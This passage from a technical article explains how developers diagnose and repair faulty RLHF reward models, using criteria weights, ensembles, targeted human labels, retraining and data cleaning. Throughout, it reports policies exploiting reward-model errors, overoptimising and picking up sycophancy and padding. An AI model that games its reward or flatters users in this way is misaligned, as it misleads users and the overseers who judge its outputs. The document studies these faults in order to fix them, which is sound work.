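Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other losses. The researchers also class sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as hard to correct. Scores typically had a correlation of only about 0.1 with how characteristic a response was of a given model, but for some models the correlation was 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. This sensitivity might partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies from reward models of the same lineage.

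### A reward with editable weights

For a bias like sycophancy, the developer can replace the single learned score with a sum of separately judged behaviours. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. A language model scored each response on every criterion and also ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted the weights that best reproduced the rankings:

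reward = Σ weight × criterion score

They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised the reward even though it is against the constitution. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The developer can see a fault like Gemma's in a single weight and change it, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden among billions of parameters.

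One response is not enough to judge sycophancy, because agreement may be sincere. The grader therefore checks whether the response differs in substance from new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

To test the repair, the researchers added a penalty on sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the models on the selections. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and maths solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

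A developer who doesn't know which weights will be wrong can constrain their signs in advance, so that desirable behaviours never get negative weights and undesirable ones never get positive weights. Results with these constraints were similar. The constraints don't control the size of a weight, so a criterion can still have no effect on the reward.

The choice of criteria can itself block a bias. The researchers changed some preference labels to favour jobs that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the criteria changed little, even without sign constraints. One criterion measures whether a model treats people differently by gender, but none measures which gender benefits, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype.

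A drawback of this approach is that each response needs dozens of judgements. The experiments also used only one selection from a fixed pool, which optimises against the reward much less than online training does. As the previous section described, Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies can exploit criteria-based rewards. The developer also still can't control any behaviour missing from the list.

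### Combining several reward models

When the fault varies from one reward model to another, averaging their scores can reduce it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious combinations from earlier work. One uses the lowest score that any model gives, and the other takes account of how much the models disagree. In this invented example, only the third model recognises that a response is padded:

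| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Padded | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The padded response ranks first by mean score, but the plain one does by lowest score. If the third model also gave the padded response 0.90, the padded response would rank first under both rules.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward-model ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but neither stopped policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the reward models are unbiased, the loss from their errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the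 number of models n grows. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many models, and adding models does not remove a bias common to all of them.

The loss of information from overlapping errors is easy to calculate. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than two.

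They also compared six ways of combining scores from five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions. A very small language model wrote all the answers. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the questions. The lowest-score rule and the rule that penalised disagreement both reached 10.8 per cent, or one more question. The best single model, chosen on separate data, reached 7.5 per cent. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. About 37 per cent of the questions had a correct answer available, and every rule missed most of these. Across all possible groups, however, five models beat single ones by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8).

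Disagreement between the models is therefore a poor way to detect errors they share. If every model overrates a padded answer by one point, the scores look the same as if the answer were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as human judgement or an answer key, can distinguish the two cases. Longer training exposes the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a reward from several evaluators rose more smoothly than a reward from one, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell.

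### Buying human labels where they count

If all the reward models agree with one another but not with people, the developer needs human labels. Labelling everything again is rarely necessary. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to choose which pairs people should check:

1. A general language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores each training pair. The program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest.
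3. The sorted gaps fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. The program marks the end of the first drop (the elbow) and the start of the second (the knee).
4. Pairs before the elbow keep their labels. If the gap at the elbow is 2.0, the program reverses the labels of pairs with gaps below −2.0, because the reward model strongly contradicts them.
5. People start labelling at −2.0, where the labels are often wrong but reversing them automatically would be less reliable.
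6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs whose labels seem safe. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers tested the method on two public datasets that already had human labels, revealing only the labels for the pairs it selected. On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 per cent with human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs. Each targeted label in that dataset added about 16 times as much accuracy as a randomly placed one. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with 7 per cent of the human labels.

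They then used the resulting reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with those of the model before DPO:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue win rate (%) | Summary win rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
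| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Labelling 6 per cent of 100,000 pairs at a dollar each would cost $6,000, instead of $100,000 for all of them. But the rule selects pairs on which the reward model contradicts a label or scores both responses about equally. If GPT-4o and the reward model both favour flattery, pairs with flattering responses will be among those with the largest score gaps, and people will rarely see them. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a small sample of the pairs with the largest gaps, less than 0.1 per cent of the data. To repair a known bias, a developer should also have people label the current policy's highest-scoring responses and pairs that differ in the suspect feature.

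More labels also can't remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If this is right, a developer would need raters working under different conditions.

### Retraining the reward model on current responses

Ackermann and colleagues show that once the policy's responses have changed, collecting more labels on the old responses may not help. A reward model of limited size fits its training responses at the expense of others, so it could score the current responses wrongly even with unlimited labels on the old ones.

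Wolf and colleagues tested the direct remedy, retraining the reward model, over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. Later rounds avoided the collapse seen in the first, but gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

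Old labels are therefore worth keeping if they were right for the responses they described. They mislead when the labeller had the fault the developer is trying to remove, or when people's preferences have since changed. To account for changing preferences, *Controllable AI* describes a method that gives older labels exponentially less weight. If the weight halves every three months, a year-old label counts one sixteenth as much as a new one.

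Policies were harder to repair than reward models. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round didn't recover once they had overoptimised, even with a new reward model. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters helped on average but didn't repair the worst runs. A larger reward model considerably improved the results of both this mixture and ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds.

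Where new labels are unavailable, Ackermann and colleagues adjust the old ones. They weight each pair by how much likelier the current policy is to write its two responses:

weight = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

If the chosen response is now three times as likely and the rejected response is half as likely, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This weighting focuses the new reward model's training on pairs that resemble the policy's current output. The developer must know the old policy's probabilities, and the method can't supply labels for behaviour the old policy never showed.

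In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, according to the gold reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Reweighting probably accounts for only part of these gains, because the researchers also moved the reference policy forward at each stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 71.7. Because extreme weights make training unstable, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks even a weight of 72 billion to about 1.03.

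These policies improved without restarting, unlike those that Wolf and colleagues continued. One likely reason is the KL penalty, which was 0.05 for these policies and 0.0001 for theirs, though the reward scales may differ. A developer can probably continue from a policy whose held-out score is still close to its peak, but should restart from an earlier checkpoint if the score has collapsed.

### Cleaning reused data

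Repairing a reward model doesn't clean the data that the faulty version helped produce, such as the fine-tuning data in which OpenAI found the goblins. There is little direct evidence on how to clean such data, and *RLTHF* is the closest test of the main cleaning steps.

For stored preference pairs, the developer can rescore both responses with the repaired reward model, reverse labels that strongly conflict with the new scores and hold back doubtful ones. Xu and colleagues found that after five rounds on the dialogue data, accuracy reached 87.7 per cent with the full method but only 75.8 per cent when they neither held back doubtful pairs nor repeated the human labels. They also credit the cleaner data for the policies that beat those trained entirely on human labels. Rescoring with the faulty reward model would make the labels worse, because a model biased towards length would reverse correct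 labels that favour short answers.

For stored responses used in fine-tuning, changing the labels isn't enough, because the policy learns to imitate the text itself. The safest source of replacements is a checkpoint from before the fault. If regenerating every response is impractical, the developer can reduce the habit that the faulty reward reinforced to its earlier frequency. For example, if 3 per cent of stored responses contain the habit, compared with 1 per cent before the fault, removing about two thirds of those responses at random restores the old rate. This keeps some legitimate uses, which removing all of them would not. The method works only for habits that a program or judge can detect.

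Carried-over errors are much easier to limit and repair if developers record which policy generated each stored response and which reward model scored it. They can then find affected data by date and version instead of searching the whole dataset for known symptoms.

### From symptom to remedy

The developer should first stop the run and save the current policy as evidence. The next step is to score pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect feature. If the reward model favours the feature and people don't, the reward model needs repair. If it doesn't favour the feature, the reused data is the likelier source. The symptom then suggests what to try:

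| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises while the held-out score falls | Return to the best checkpoint and lower the KL cap | Regular held-out scoring, and any gains from longer training |
| Scores favour or penalise length, doubt or position | Remove that direction from the reward model | A few hundred contrasting examples, and perhaps a point of accuracy |
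| Removing the bias also damages useful behaviour | Use separate criteria and change their weights | Dozens of AI judgements per response |
| Reward models disagree about the top responses | Average them, or use the lowest score | Memory and another scoring pass for each model |
| Reward models agree with one another but not with people | Buy targeted human labels | A dollar or more per label, often for thousands of pairs |
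| Accuracy is good on old responses but poor on current ones | Add new labels and retrain the reward model | New labels, reward-model training and another policy run |
| The habit returns in a model trained with a repaired reward | Clean or regenerate the reused data | Rescoring, reading samples and possibly writing new responses |

Any change to the reward model also requires a new policy run, because the existing policy keeps the behavior it has learned. The new run should start from a checkpoint that predates the fault, and the developer should repeat the test that first revealed the fault.
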